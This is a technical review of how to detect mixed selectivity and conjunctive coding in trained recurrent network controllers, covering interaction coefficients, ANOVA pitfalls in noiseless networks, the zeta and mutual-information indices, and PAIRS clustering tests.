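# Detecting Mixed Selectivity and Conjunctive Coding in Trained Recurrent Network Controllers

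## Recurrent controllers, task variables and the kinds of selectivity

A recurrent neural network has a hidden layer that receives, at each time step, both new input and its own activity from the previous step. Researchers train such networks to make choices, issue movement commands or steer a simulated agent, and a network whose outputs are actions like these is called a *controller*. After training, the hidden layer's activity carries information about the task, such as which stimulus appeared, which rule is in force and which action is due. Most single units respond to several of these variables at once, a property that neuroscientists call *mixed selectivity*. Some respond to a combination of variables in a way that no sum of separate responses can explain, which is called *conjunctive coding*. Examining units one by one is therefore not enough to determine what the network represents.

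### The network and its training

Let the hidden layer have $N$ units, and let the vector $h_t$ list their activities at step $t$. The standard network is then

$$h_t = f(W_{rec}\,h_{t-1} + W_{in}\,u_t + c + \eta_t), \qquad y_t = W_{out}\,h_t + c_{out}.$$

Here $u_t$ is the input and $y_t$ is the output. The input weights $W_{in}$ carry the input to the hidden units, the recurrent weights $W_{rec}$ carry the previous activity back to them, and the output weights $W_{out}$ turn the resulting activity into an action. The constants $c$ and $c_{out}$ are biases, and $\eta_t$ is random noise. The nonlinearity $f$ acts on each unit separately. Common choices are tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1, and the rectifier, which sets negative numbers to zero. *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (2026) likewise describes hidden units as combining incoming signals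 with the network's current state.

Many papers write the equation in continuous time, with an internal variable $x$ for each unit that drifts towards its summed input at a pace set by a time constant $\tau$:

$$\tau\,\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + W_{rec}\,f(x) + W_{in}\,u + c + \eta.$$

The unit's activity is $f(x)$. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) used this form for networks of 100 units and three input channels, with a time step of 20 milliseconds. If the time step equals $\tau$, this form reduces to the first equation.

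In supervised training, the experimenter supplies the correct output and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. In reward-based training, the network outputs probabilities over actions, the simulation draws one action, and the only feedback is the reward that follows. Song, Yang and Wang (2017), in *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, added a second network that guides learning by predicting future reward from the decision network's activity. In *Category learning in a recurrent neural network with reinforcement learning*, a policy-gradient algorithm changes all three sets of weights (input, recurrent and output).

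*Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025) applied both kinds of training to the same task, using networks of 250 units with seven inputs: a fixation signal, two pairs of stimulus signals that belong to two contexts, and a cue for each context. Each quantity has its own input channels, so any mixing of stimulus and context must occur in the hidden layer.

The past reaches the output only through $h_{t-1}$, so if two moments bring the same input but call for different actions, their hidden states have to differ. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* uses a mouse conditioning experiment as its working example for recurrent networks. An odour announced a drop of liquid 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later, and the animal observes nothing both while it waits for the drop and between trials. In the first version of the task, every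 odour led to a reward, so the animal can tell from the last event which of these two periods it is in. In the second version, one reward in ten was omitted, so a long silence after an odour may mean that the drop is late or that the trial ended without one. A network that predicts reward here has to hold in its hidden state both the odour and some trace of the time since.

### Conditions, states and subspaces

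A *task variable* is a quantity that describes the task at a given moment, such as the stimulus, the rule or the chosen action. A *condition* is one combination of values of the task variables. The *population state* is the activity of all $N$ units at one moment, taken as a point in a space with one axis per unit.

Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, arrange the data as a matrix with a row for each neuron and a column for each condition. Each row shows how one neuron responds across conditions. Each column is a population state, and together the columns form a cloud of points. A pattern that is obvious in the shape of the cloud may be invisible in any single row. In a trained network, the experimenter has the whole matrix and the weights, which nobody has for a brain.

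A *subspace* is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional set of directions in this space. It may run along the axes of a few units or diagonally across all of them. A *linear readout* takes a weighted sum of the activities, $w \cdot h$, and compares it with a threshold. Linear readouts matter for controllers because the output layer $W_{out}$ is one.

An *unconstrained network* is trained only to perform its task, with no limit on the rank, sparsity or sign of its connections and no penalty on its activity. By contrast, *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* fixed 80% of its units as excitatory and 20% as inhibitory, so that all outgoing connections of a unit share one sign. Without such constraints, little ties a variable to a particular unit. If $f$ were the identity, one could rotate the hidden state by any matrix $R$, replace $W_{rec}$ by $R\,W_{rec}R^{T}$, adjust the input and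 output weights to match, and get the same behaviour from units with quite different responses. A nonlinear $f$ that acts on each unit separately removes only part of this freedom.

### Two variables, three codes

Take two binary variables, $a$ and $b$, each −1 or +1. They give four conditions. A hidden layer could encode them as follows.

| Condition (a, b) | Pure code: (a, b) | Linear mixed code: ((a+b)/√2, (a−b)/√2) | Conjunctive code: (a, b, ab) |
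|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | (1, 1) | (√2, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (+1, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, √2) | (1, −1, −1) |
| (−1, +1) | (−1, 1) | (0, −√2) | (−1, 1, −1) |
| (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−√2, 0) | (−1, −1, 1) |

In the pure code, each unit responds to one variable. In the linear mixed code, both units respond to both variables, but the four points still form the same square, turned by 45 degrees (and with the sign of the second unit flipped), so the distances between them are unchanged. The conjunctive code adds a unit that responds to the product $ab$, which moves two opposite corners of the square above its plane and the other two below it, forming a regular tetrahedron.

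The definitions of selectivity follow from a small piece of algebra. Any response $r$ to two binary variables has exactly one expression of the form

$$r = \beta_0 + \beta_a\,a + \beta_b\,b + \beta_{ab}\,ab,$$

since there are four conditions and four coefficients. A unit has *pure selectivity* if only $\beta_a$ or only $\beta_b$ differs from zero and $\beta_{ab}$ is zero. It has *linear mixed selectivity* if $\beta_a$ and $\beta_b$ both differ from zero and $\beta_{ab}$ is still zero. Any unit with a nonzero $\beta_{ab}$ has *nonlinear mixed selectivity*; at the level of a unit, conjunctive coding is another name for this. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, draw the lines in the same places and add a condition that is easy to overlook: the variables must be statistically independent. If $a$ and $b$ always change together, nobody can tell a response to one from a response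 to the other.

In statistics, $\beta_{ab}$ is called an interaction, and *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* points out that interactions come in different forms. The familiar form is the "grandmother cell", which fires for only one combination. A unit that is active only at (+1, +1) has the response $(1 + a + b + ab)/4$, which includes a constant, both main effects and the interaction. By contrast, the response of the third unit of the conjunctive code does not depend on $a$ once it is averaged over $b$.

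What the product buys becomes clear with the exclusive-or, a response that should occur when $a$ and $b$ differ and not when they agree. Let a linear readout of the pure code have weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and a constant $\theta$. A response at (+1, −1) and at (−1, +1) requires

$$w_1 - w_2 + \theta > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -w_1 + w_2 + \theta > 0,$$

and adding these gives $\theta > 0$. Silence at (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) requires

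$$w_1 + w_2 + \theta < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -w_1 - w_2 + \theta < 0,$$

which gives $\theta < 0$. No weights do both. The linear mixed code fares no better, because any weighted sum of $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$ is also a weighted sum of $a$ and $b$. From the conjunctive code the answer is immediate: give the third unit the weight −1 and the others none.

There are 16 ways to sort four conditions into "respond" and "do not respond". A linear readout of either of the first two codes can perform 14 of them, all except exclusive-or and its negation. A linear readout of the third code can perform all 16.

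A rule that changes with context has the same structure as the exclusive-or. Let a cue $k$, again −1 or +1, decide whether the correct action follows stimulus $s_1$ or stimulus $s_2$. The action is then $\tfrac{1}{2}(s_1 + s_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}k(s_1 - s_2)$, which contains products of cue and stimulus. No linear readout of the three separate variables can produce this action, by the same argument with $\theta$. Since a controller's output layer is linear, the hidden state of any controller that solves this task must contain nonlinear mixing by the time the controller responds.

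### Where the idea came from

Tye and colleagues trace the use of mixing to Frank Rosenblatt's original perceptron, whose intermediate layer had random connections to the inputs, which let a simple readout separate inputs it otherwise could not. The classic account of conjunctive units comes from the parallel distributed processing programme of the 1980s, which modelled cognition with networks of simple units. In *Distributed Representations* (1986), Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart imagine one group of units for the horizontal position of a dot and another for the vertical. The network should respond to $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$ but not to $(x_1, y_2)$ or $(x_2, y_1)$. All four units then have to drive the response, so nothing prevents a response when $x_1$ appears with $y_2$. Their first remedy, under the heading "Conjunctive Encoding", is a unit for every combination of values, but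 they note that the precision with which $n$ such units can locate a dot grows only with the square root of $n$. They then consider units with large, overlapping zones, each covering many combinations. This scheme can locate a dot equally precisely with far fewer units, as long as few dots appear at once.

The phrase "mixed selectivity" came later. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* traces it to work on neurons in the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain most closely tied to rules and plans, but Rigotti, Ben Dayan Rubin and colleagues (2010) had already used it for model neurons in *Internal Representation of Task Rules by Recurrent Dynamics*. Their recurrent networks held the current rule as a stable pattern of activity, and they found that context-dependent behaviour requires neurons selective for combinations of stimulus and inner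 state. Random connections supplied such neurons, and on average a task needed only three times as many randomly connected neurons as a network designed for the purpose. Recordings from monkeys that memorised sequences of objects then made the idea prominent in neuroscience.

Researchers still dispute how common nonlinear mixing is in the brain. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* found only limited amounts in both areas.

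### Why mixing may help

Flexible readout is one benefit of the conjunctive code, and the count of 14 against 16 understates it because the gap widens quickly as the number of conditions grows. The code also has a drawback, which Tye and colleagues describe as a loss of the ability to exploit regularities in new situations. In the example, if a readout is trained to decode $a$ from the conjunctive code only with $b = +1$, the first and third units are identical during training, and a training method that prefers small weights gives them equal weights. When $b$ changes to $-1$, the third unit changes sign, the two contributions cancel, and the readout outputs zero, whereas a readout trained on the pure code would still work.

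The other benefit concerns noise. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, compared codes for stimuli with $K$ features, each of which takes $n$ values. In a code of order $O$ every neuron responds to one combination of $O$ feature values. For shape and colour, a code of order 1 has neurons for "square" and "red", and a code of order 2 has a neuron for red squares. (They count additive mixing as pure, which is reasonable given that it leaves the geometry alone.) A noisy response leads to an error when it lands closer to the pattern of another stimulus than to its own, so what matters is the distance $\Delta$ between the two most similar patterns, relative to the energy $P$, the summed squared activity. They derive

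$$\frac{\Delta^2}{P} = \frac{2O}{K},$$

which grows with every step of mixing. With shape and colour the sum is easy to check. In the code of order 1 two neurons are active, and a change of colour switches one off and another on; in the code of order 2 the same change has the same effect, but only one neuron is active at a time. The distance is equal and the energy is half.

With Gaussian noise and the best possible decoder, the error rate is about $N_\Delta\,Q\!\left(\mathrm{SNR}/\sqrt{2K/O}\right)$, where $Q$ is the upper tail of the normal distribution, SNR is the population's signal-to-noise ratio, and $N_\Delta$ is the number of stimuli at the minimum distance. For three features of five values each and an SNR of 9, the formula gives roughly 1.4 errors per thousand stimuli for the pure code and 1.2 per hundred million for the fully mixed one.

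Johnston and colleagues work out several limits to this advantage. The fully mixed code in that case needs 125 neurons, while the pure code needs 15. When they count the energy needed to maintain neurons as well as the energy used by their activity, some mixed code still outperforms the pure one whenever the total energy is at least $n^2K^2$. In a fully mixed code, every stimulus is also equally far from every other, so a line at 90 degrees is as likely to be mistaken for one at 180 degrees as for one at 100. If large errors are penalized more than small ones, pure codes do better at low energy.

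The argument applies to an artificial controller only if its hidden layer has noise, the term $\eta_t$ in the network equation. Without this noise, the only remaining requirement is a readout that solves the task.

### Three meanings of "represents"

Saying that a network represents $a$ may mean only that someone can predict $a$ from the population state. Researchers do this with a *decoder*, also called a probe, which is a classifier or regression trained to output the task variable when given the state. The claim therefore depends on the decoder. A linear decoder can recover $a$ from all three codes, but it cannot recover the product $ab$ from the first two. A decoder that can multiply can recover $ab$ even from the pure code, because it computes the product itself.

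A stronger claim is that the variable has its own direction, along which the state moves when that variable changes and the others stay fixed. In the linear mixed code, $a$ has such a direction, the diagonal between the two units, even though neither unit is specific to it. A variable can be decoded without having its own direction. If $a$ and $b$ agree on every trial and the hidden layer has a single unit that follows $a$, a decoder for $b$ will be right every time even though $b$ has no direction.

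The strongest claim is that the network uses the variable. If the conjunctive code has an output layer with the weights (1, 0, 0), the present action depends on $a$ alone. A decoder can still find $b$ and $ab$, which each have their own direction, but they could affect only later actions, and only if the recurrent weights fed them into later states that the output layer reads. Evidence that the network uses a variable therefore has to come from the weights or from an intervention, such as removing a direction while the network runs. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, treat selectivity as a proxy and test what fails when they remove a part of the state. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes a network that had learned to remember a location on a track.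 Two directions of its activity were enough to decode the agent's location accurately, while single units typically mixed location with speed. Testing whether the network used those directions in its computation required separate methods.

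## Testing single units for mixed and conjunctive selectivity

The most direct way to look for mixed selectivity is to estimate the coefficients that define each unit's selectivity separately. Neuroscientists developed this procedure for recorded neurons, and the calculations are almost the same for trained networks. But the results mean something different, mainly because a simulated unit has little or no noise.

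### The test step by step

Suppose a controller's task has two binary variables, $a$ and $b$. The experimenter runs the network in all four conditions, records the unit's activity over a chosen stretch of time and averages the trials of each condition. This leaves four numbers, $r_{++}$, $r_{+-}$, $r_{-+}$ and $r_{--}$, where the first sign is the value of $a$ and the second that of $b$. The model is the four-term expression that defined the kinds of selectivity, now with one letter per coefficient:

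$$r = \mu + \alpha a + \beta b + \gamma ab.$$

If every condition counts equally, $\mu$ is the mean of the four responses and the other coefficients are

$$\alpha = \tfrac{1}{4}(r_{++} + r_{+-} - r_{-+} - r_{--}),$$
$$\beta = \tfrac{1}{4}(r_{++} - r_{+-} + r_{-+} - r_{--}),$$
$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{4}(r_{++} - r_{+-} - r_{-+} + r_{--}).$$

The bracket for $\gamma$ is the effect of $a$ when $b = +1$ minus the effect of $a$ when $b = -1$, which *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* calls a difference in differences. The unit is then labeled pure, linear mixed or nonlinear mixed according to which of the three coefficients differ from zero.

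The label leaves out how large the interaction is. Over the four conditions $a$, $b$ and $ab$ each average zero, have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, so the variance of the response is exactly $\alpha^2 + \beta^2 + \gamma^2$. The *interaction share* is the part of it that comes from the product:

$$\frac{\gamma^2}{\alpha^2 + \beta^2 + \gamma^2}.$$

A two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA) makes the same decomposition and tests each part for significance. It also handles variables with more than two values, where the interaction has several coefficients instead of one. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* applies it to neurons in monkeys that saw two stimuli in sequence. The two factors were the location of a stimulus and whether it came first or second. The response was the mean firing rate during each 500-millisecond stimulus,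 and each location needed at least six trials. A neuron counted as nonlinear mixed if its interaction was significant at the 5% level, as it was for 35 of 404 prefrontal neurons (8.7%) and 29 of 654 parietal ones (4.4%). About one in twenty neurons with no interaction would pass a test at that level, so chance alone could account for the parietal figure.

### Three units with the same input

Now let three units receive the same purely additive input, $a + b$, and differ only in their nonlinearity or bias.

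| Response | (+1, +1) | (+1, −1) | (−1, +1) | (−1, −1) | α = β | γ | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input itself: a + b | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| max(0, a + b) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| tanh(a + b + 1) | 0.995 | 0.762 | 0.762 | −0.762 | 0.439 | −0.322 | about 0.21 |
| tanh(a + b) | 0.964 | 0 | 0 | −0.964 | 0.482 | 0 | 0 |

By this test, the rectified unit and the tanh unit with a bias are nonlinear mixed, and the tanh unit without a bias is linear mixed, although all three have identical wiring from $a$ and $b$. The tanh curve flattens equally on both sides of zero, so without a bias the two bends cancel. A bias of 1 shifts the unit to a part of the curve where they do not cancel. The rectified unit is just as sensitive to bias. Its share falls to about 0.05 with a bias of 1. With a bias of 2 the share is 0, because the input never drops below zero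 and the rectifier has no effect.

The result also depends on whether the analyst measures the unit before or after the nonlinearity. In the continuous-time form of the network equation, $x$ is the internal variable and $f(x)$ is the activity. If $x$ settles at $a + b$, it has no interaction, but $f(x)$ may have a large one. In a working recurrent network, $x$ also receives the outputs of other nonlinear units, so it can carry interactions of its own. Measuring $f(x)$ is the sensible choice because the output and recurrent weights act on it.

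The rectified unit's interaction is real. Combined with the plain input, it gives $a + b - 2\max(0, a+b)$, which is −2 when $a$ and $b$ agree and 0 when they differ, and so solves the exclusive-or. But a rectified unit near its threshold produces this interaction whether or not it was useful in training, so finding the interaction is weak evidence that the network learned to combine $a$ with $b$.

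A third variable can act as the bias. Let the unit be $\tanh(a + b + c)$, with $c$ also −1 or +1. In trials with $c = +1$ alone, the interaction share is 0.21. With $c = -1$, the share is the same but $\gamma$ has the opposite sign. Over both sets of trials, the interaction of $a$ and $b$ averages to zero, leaving a three-way interaction that a two-way test does not estimate. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* raises the related concern that some neurons that look pure may be mixed neurons that nobody tested on enough variables.

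The activation function also shapes selectivity across whole trained networks. Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, trained networks of 100 units with rectified, sigmoid or tanh activations to similar performance on the same tasks, with a penalty on activity. They treated each unit's responses across all trials and time steps as one point and examined how the points were distributed. In a context-dependent decision task, rectified and sigmoid units formed a cross with continuously filled arms, while most tanh units lay in one large central cluster with a few far outside it. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, found that tanh networks with one hidden layer tend to take on the structure of the required outputs,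 while rectified networks with one hidden layer keep more of the structure of the inputs. A comparison of selectivity between two controllers should therefore hold the activation function fixed, because otherwise any difference may mostly reflect that choice.

### Why p-values lose their meaning

A p-value is the probability that noise alone would produce an estimate at least as large as the observed one. If each trial adds independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and each condition has $n$ trials, the test statistic for the interaction is about

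$$t = \frac{2\gamma\sqrt{n}}{\sigma},$$

and values beyond roughly ±2 pass at the 5% level. Take a unit with $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.05$, whose interaction share is 0.0002. With six trials per condition $t$ is about 1, and the unit counts as linear mixed. With 100 trials $t$ is 4, and the same unit counts as nonlinear mixed. An animal's patience limits $n$, and nothing comparable limits a simulation. Without noise, $\sigma$ is zero and any nonzero $\gamma$ is infinitely significant.

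Counts of significant units then carry little information. In *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, for example, 99.9% of the 1,000 units in a randomly connected network passed an interaction test. It is better to report an effect size, preferably as a distribution over units, because any cut-off between "linear" and "nonlinear" is arbitrary.

If the network has noise, effect sizes also need correcting. Squaring turns random error into a positive amount, so each squared coefficient is too large by $\sigma^2/4n$ on average. A unit that responds to nothing has three coefficients made of equal amounts of noise, so its expected interaction share is 1/3, the same as for the rectified unit in the table. The remedy is to subtract $\sigma^2/4n$ from each square and set aside units that barely vary between conditions. *A distributed and efficient population code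 of mixed selectivity neurons* reports the same effect with a different index, the absolute difference of differences divided by the sum of the four responses, or $|\gamma|/\mu$ in the present notation. In theory this index is zero for any cell without nonlinear mixing, but it was about 0.2 when the trial labels were shuffled.

### Scaling and timing

The rectified unit $\max(0, a+b)$ has an index $|\gamma|/\mu$ of 1, the maximum, but an interaction share of 1/3. Adding a constant to a unit's activity changes the index but not the share. For $\tanh(a+b)$, the four responses sum to zero, so the index is undefined. The index therefore suits only units whose activity cannot go negative.

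Transforming the responses is riskier because it can remove an interaction. A unit with the response $e^{a+b}$ has an interaction share of 0.22, but the share falls to 0 after a log transform. No increasing transformation can remove the interaction of a unit that follows $ab$, because the effect of $a$ reverses direction when $b$ changes sign. Checking for such reversals is a quick way to find interactions that do not depend on the scale of measurement.

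The choice of time window can make a unit look mixed when it isn't, or hide mixing that is there. Suppose a unit follows $a$ early in the trial and $b$ late. Its average over the trial is $\tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}b$, which is linear mixed, although the unit never responds to both at once. An interaction that changes sign halfway through the trial averages to zero. The usual solution is to repeat the test in a window that slides along the trial. *Reconciling persistent and dynamic hypotheses of working memory coding in prefrontal cortex* did this for neurons that carried both the size of a reward and a location, found little evidence of an interaction, and concluded that most of the mixed neurons combined the two linearly. Repeating the test also produces more false positives. With 20 independent windows and a 5% threshold, a neuron with no interaction has a 64% chance of appearing to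 have one in at least one window.

### Continuous and correlated variables

Continuous variables such as position, speed and strength of evidence can be divided into levels before testing. *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* divided value into seven levels, ran an ANOVA on each neuron and compared its $F$ statistics with those from 1,000 random permutations of the firing rates. A permutation test doesn't require assuming a shape for the noise distribution, but with unlimited trials it can still find negligible effects significant.

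A second option keeps the whole tuning curve, the unit's response as a function of the continuous variable. *Multicentric tracking of multiple agents by anterior cingulate cortex* computed tuning curves in two conditions and regressed one on the other. A slope other than 1 means the condition multiplies the response, which is an interaction, whereas a nonzero offset alone means it only adds to the response. The median slope was 0.85. Noise in the predictor curve also pulls a slope below 1, so this measure needs a control in recorded neurons but not in a noiseless network.

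The third option suits networks best because it needs full control of the inputs. *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks* (2026) takes an input $x$ and a reference input $r$, swaps feature $i$, feature $j$ or both for their reference values, and leaves every other feature alone. With only the two features written out, the contrast is

$$\Delta_{ij} f = \bigl[f(x_i, x_j) - f(r_i, x_j)\bigr] - \bigl[f(x_i, r_j) - f(r_i, r_j)\bigr].$$

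The strength of the interaction is the average size of $\Delta_{ij} f$ over many such pairs. It is zero for any function that is additive in the two features, even if the function is nonlinear in each, and with inputs of ±1 it equals $4|\gamma|$. The paper applies this measure to a network's final output, but $f$ could also be the activity of one hidden unit. The measure works only for variables the experimenter can set, which excludes the network's chosen action, because the experimenter can't change that action while keeping everything else the same.

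Correlated variables cause problems that more data cannot fix. If $a$ and $b$ tend to agree, they share part of the response's variance, and the squared coefficients no longer add up to the total. With continuous variables, correlation can also distort the interaction term. Suppose a unit responds only to $s$, its response curve contains $s^2$, and $v$ is correlated with $s$. A regression on $s$, $v$ and $sv$ has no $s^2$ term, so $sv$ absorbs some of the curvature and the pure unit appears conjunctive. Fitting a flexible curve for each variable before adding the product reduces this risk.

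In many simulations the experimenter can run all combinations equally often, which removes the correlation, but some combinations never occur. Wu (2019), in *Mixed Selectivity via Unsupervised Learning in Neural Networks*, trained networks on a T-shaped maze in which the correct turn alternates from trial to trial. The left arm is visited only on left-turn trials, so location and context cannot be separated there, and Wu analyzed only the central arm.

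The action is the hardest case, because a good controller makes it a function of the other variables. Under the context-dependent rule, the action is $\tfrac{1}{2}(s_1 + s_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}k(s_1 - s_2)$ for stimuli $s_1$ and $s_2$ and cue $k$. A unit that simply follows the action has four coefficients of equal magnitude in terms of cue and stimuli, and two of them belong to products, so its interaction share is 1/2. The unit is strongly conjunctive when described by cue and stimuli, but pure when described by the action. Both descriptions are correct, and no test on the unit's responses in correct trials can distinguish them. Error trials help a little, because the action departs from the rule in those trials.

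### What different papers count as mixed

Zhang, Liu and Chen (2021), in *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation*, trained 20 networks on this kind of rule. A cue lasting 400 milliseconds announced whether colour or motion would matter, a delay of 800 milliseconds followed, and then both stimuli appeared for another 800. Each network had 256 units with the activation $\log(1 + e^x)$, a smooth version of the rectifier, and training penalised nothing but errors in the output. Zhang and colleagues called a unit selective for a variable if it responded differently to that variable's values, and they described four types of mixed unit:

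| Units that responded to | Percentage |
|---|---|
| Both context cues | 11.6% |
| Both colours, red and green | 11.3% |
| Both directions of motion | 21.8% |
| Task rule and stimulus | 21.6% |

By the definitions used here, only the last row describes mixed selectivity. Red and green are two values of one variable, as are left and right, and the two cues are two values of the context. The other count has some basis, because each colour and each cue had its own input channel, and every channel can be treated as a feature. But the strengths of the two colour channels have a correlation of about 0.73 under the distributions from which Zhang and colleagues drew the stimuli, so a unit wired to red alone would also covary with green.

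Even the 21.6% figure does not show what kind of mixing is present. Zhang and colleagues describe no interaction test, and a unit that responds to the cue while it is on and to the stimulus more than a second later would count toward that figure. They also count a unit as active only if its rate exceeds 5 hertz at some point, but do not say whether the percentages are of all 256 units or only the active ones.

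Studies that test for an interaction differ in how they treat main effects. *Multidimensional Neural Selectivity in the Primate Amygdala* reserves "mixed" for neurons with a significant interaction and no main effect, and found 11 among 308 (3.6%). Another 51 had an interaction and at least one main effect. Under the definition used here, all 62 (20%) are nonlinear mixed. In *Distributed functions of prefrontal and parietal cortices during sequential categorical decisions*, the animal judges whether the categories of two stimuli match, and a neuron with an interaction but no main effects counts as a pure match neuron, not a mixed one. That is reasonable for the task, since the product of the two categories is the match, but it excludes from "mixed" the neurons that the amygdala study includes.

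Another rule, used in *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits*, tests for an interaction only in neurons that already show both main effects. The rule is risky for controllers because it misses gating. A unit with the response $\tfrac{1}{2}s_1(1 + k)$ follows stimulus $s_1$ when the cue $k$ selects it and stays at zero otherwise. It has a main effect of $s_1$ but none of $k$, so the rule classifies it as purely selective for $s_1$ even though its interaction share is 1/2.

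Research on the interpretability of artificial networks uses the term *polysemanticity* when a unit responds to several features. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes this as similar to mixed selectivity. The term does not distinguish additive from nonlinear mixing. Because there are so many rules for classifying units as "mixed", a percentage of mixed units can be interpreted only with the variables, the test and the set of units it refers to, and percentages from two papers are rarely comparable.

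### Measures based on model fitting

A single number per unit avoids the labels. The best-known one comes from Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, and Wu sets out how to compute it. First fit the unit's trial-averaged responses with a separate effect for each value of each variable. Then fit what remains with one coefficient for every combination of values. With $\sigma^2_{lin}$ and $\sigma^2_{non}$ for the variance that each step explains, the index is

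$$\zeta = \frac{\sigma^2_{non} - \sigma^2_{lin}}{\sigma^2_{non} + \sigma^2_{lin}},$$

which runs from −1 for a unit without interactions to +1 for a unit with nothing else. If all conditions count equally, $\zeta$ is twice the interaction share minus 1, so the rectified unit scores −1/3 and the tanh unit with a bias about −0.58.

Wu lists several faults in the index. The second step has as many coefficients as there are conditions, so it could fit the data perfectly by itself. The linear step therefore has to come first, and no later step corrects its errors. Continuous variables have to be binned, and the number of combinations is the product of the bin counts. The index also ignores trial-to-trial variability, which affects how well a downstream readout can decode the unit's activity.

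Wu's alternative needs no fitted model. It uses mutual information $I$, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and compares what the response reveals about two independent variables jointly with what it reveals about each:

$$\kappa = I(r; a, b) - I(r; a) - I(r; b).$$

A unit that follows $ab$ scores 1 bit, since its response carries no information about $a$ or $b$ alone. But $\kappa$ does not separate linear from nonlinear mixing. The additive response $a + b$ scores 0.5 bits, while the rectified unit, which has a larger interaction, scores only 0.19. Wu also argues that $\kappa$ is zero only when there is no mixing, but this is false for noiseless units. The response $2a + b$ takes a different value in each condition, so it gives 1 bit about each variable and 2 bits about both together, and $\kappa$ is 0. Most mixed units in a noiseless network have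 four distinct responses, so $\kappa$ depends on noise the experimenter adds or on how coarsely the analyst bins the activity.

To compare the two measures, Wu ranked the units of 30 maze networks by each index, set the output weights of the top or bottom units to zero and refitted the remaining output weights. Removing units with high $\kappa$ raised the prediction error more than removing units with low $\kappa$. Removing units with high $\zeta$ raised it about as much as removing units at random, possibly because $\zeta$ is a ratio, so a barely active unit can score as high as a dominant one. The removed units still drove the rest of the network through their recurrent connections, so the experiment measures how much the output layer loses without them but not what they contribute to the network's dynamics.

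## Specialised units or specialised directions

Testing units one at a time does not show how they relate to each other. Two controllers with the same number of mixed units can be organised differently. The units in one may fall into a few groups, each with its own mixture of variables, while the mixtures in the other may vary continuously, so that any division into groups is arbitrary. Groups are useful to anyone who wants to understand or disable part of a controller, because each group is already a distinct part. A network without groups may still have parts, but these would be directions in the space of population states, with many units contributing to each.

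### Do tuning vectors form groups?

A unit's coefficients, such as $(\alpha, \beta, \gamma)$, form a vector whose direction gives the mixture of variables and whose length gives the strength of the response. If units come in types, their vectors cluster around a few directions. In 2014, Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland introduced a test for this clustering, the *projection angle index of response similarity* (PAIRS), and concluded that the neurons they had recorded formed a "category-free" population.

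*Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* applies the test to 2,380 neurons. Each neuron starts as a long row of firing rates, one for every trial type and time point. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, reduces the row to eight numbers. The analyst averages the angles between each neuron's arrow and those of its $k$ nearest neighbours, then takes the median of these averages over all neurons, $\theta_{data}$. Random Gaussian arrows give a reference value, $\theta_{random}$, and the index is

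$$\mathrm{PAIRS} = \frac{\theta_{random} - \theta_{data}}{\theta_{random}}.$$

An index of 0 means that neighbours are no closer than expected by chance, and 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. For the orbitofrontal neurons, the index was between 0.67 and 0.70 for every $k$ from 2 to 39, so the angles between neighbours were about a third of those between random arrows.

PAIRS can indicate groups where none exist if the random arrows are spread evenly in all directions. Suppose that units respond to two variables, with coefficients drawn from normal distributions with standard deviations of 3 for $a$ and 1 for $b$. The units have a general preference for $a$ but form no groups. Two thirds of the units' arrows lie within 30 degrees of the $a$ axis, compared with one third when the standard deviations are equal. With many units and neighbourhoods of moderate size, PAIRS is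 about 0.4. The elliptical version, ePAIRS, avoids this error by giving the random arrows the same variance structure as the data. *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* used ePAIRS on neurons in mouse frontal cortex, keeping 26 principal components that captured 98% of the variance.

The correction matters for controllers that steer or point. If their units prefer directions spread evenly around a circle, the arrows lie close to a plane. PAIRS compares them with random arrows in eight dimensions, which are much farther apart, so the index is high even though the preferences form a continuous ring. The random arrows in ePAIRS lie near the same plane, so the index falls towards zero.

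Neither version reveals how many groups there are or what they do.

### Comparing units across tasks

In 2019, Yang and colleagues looked for functional groups of units by training one network on 20 tasks. The network had 256 units with the softplus activation $\log(1 + e^x)$. The tasks alternated randomly, and a cue indicated the current task throughout each trial. In "Go", the network responds in the direction of a stimulus, and in "Anti", it responds in the opposite direction. In "DM1" (decision-making 1), it picks the stronger of two stimuli in the first of two input channels. Other tasks add a delay, a second channel to ignore, or a comparison with an earlier stimulus.

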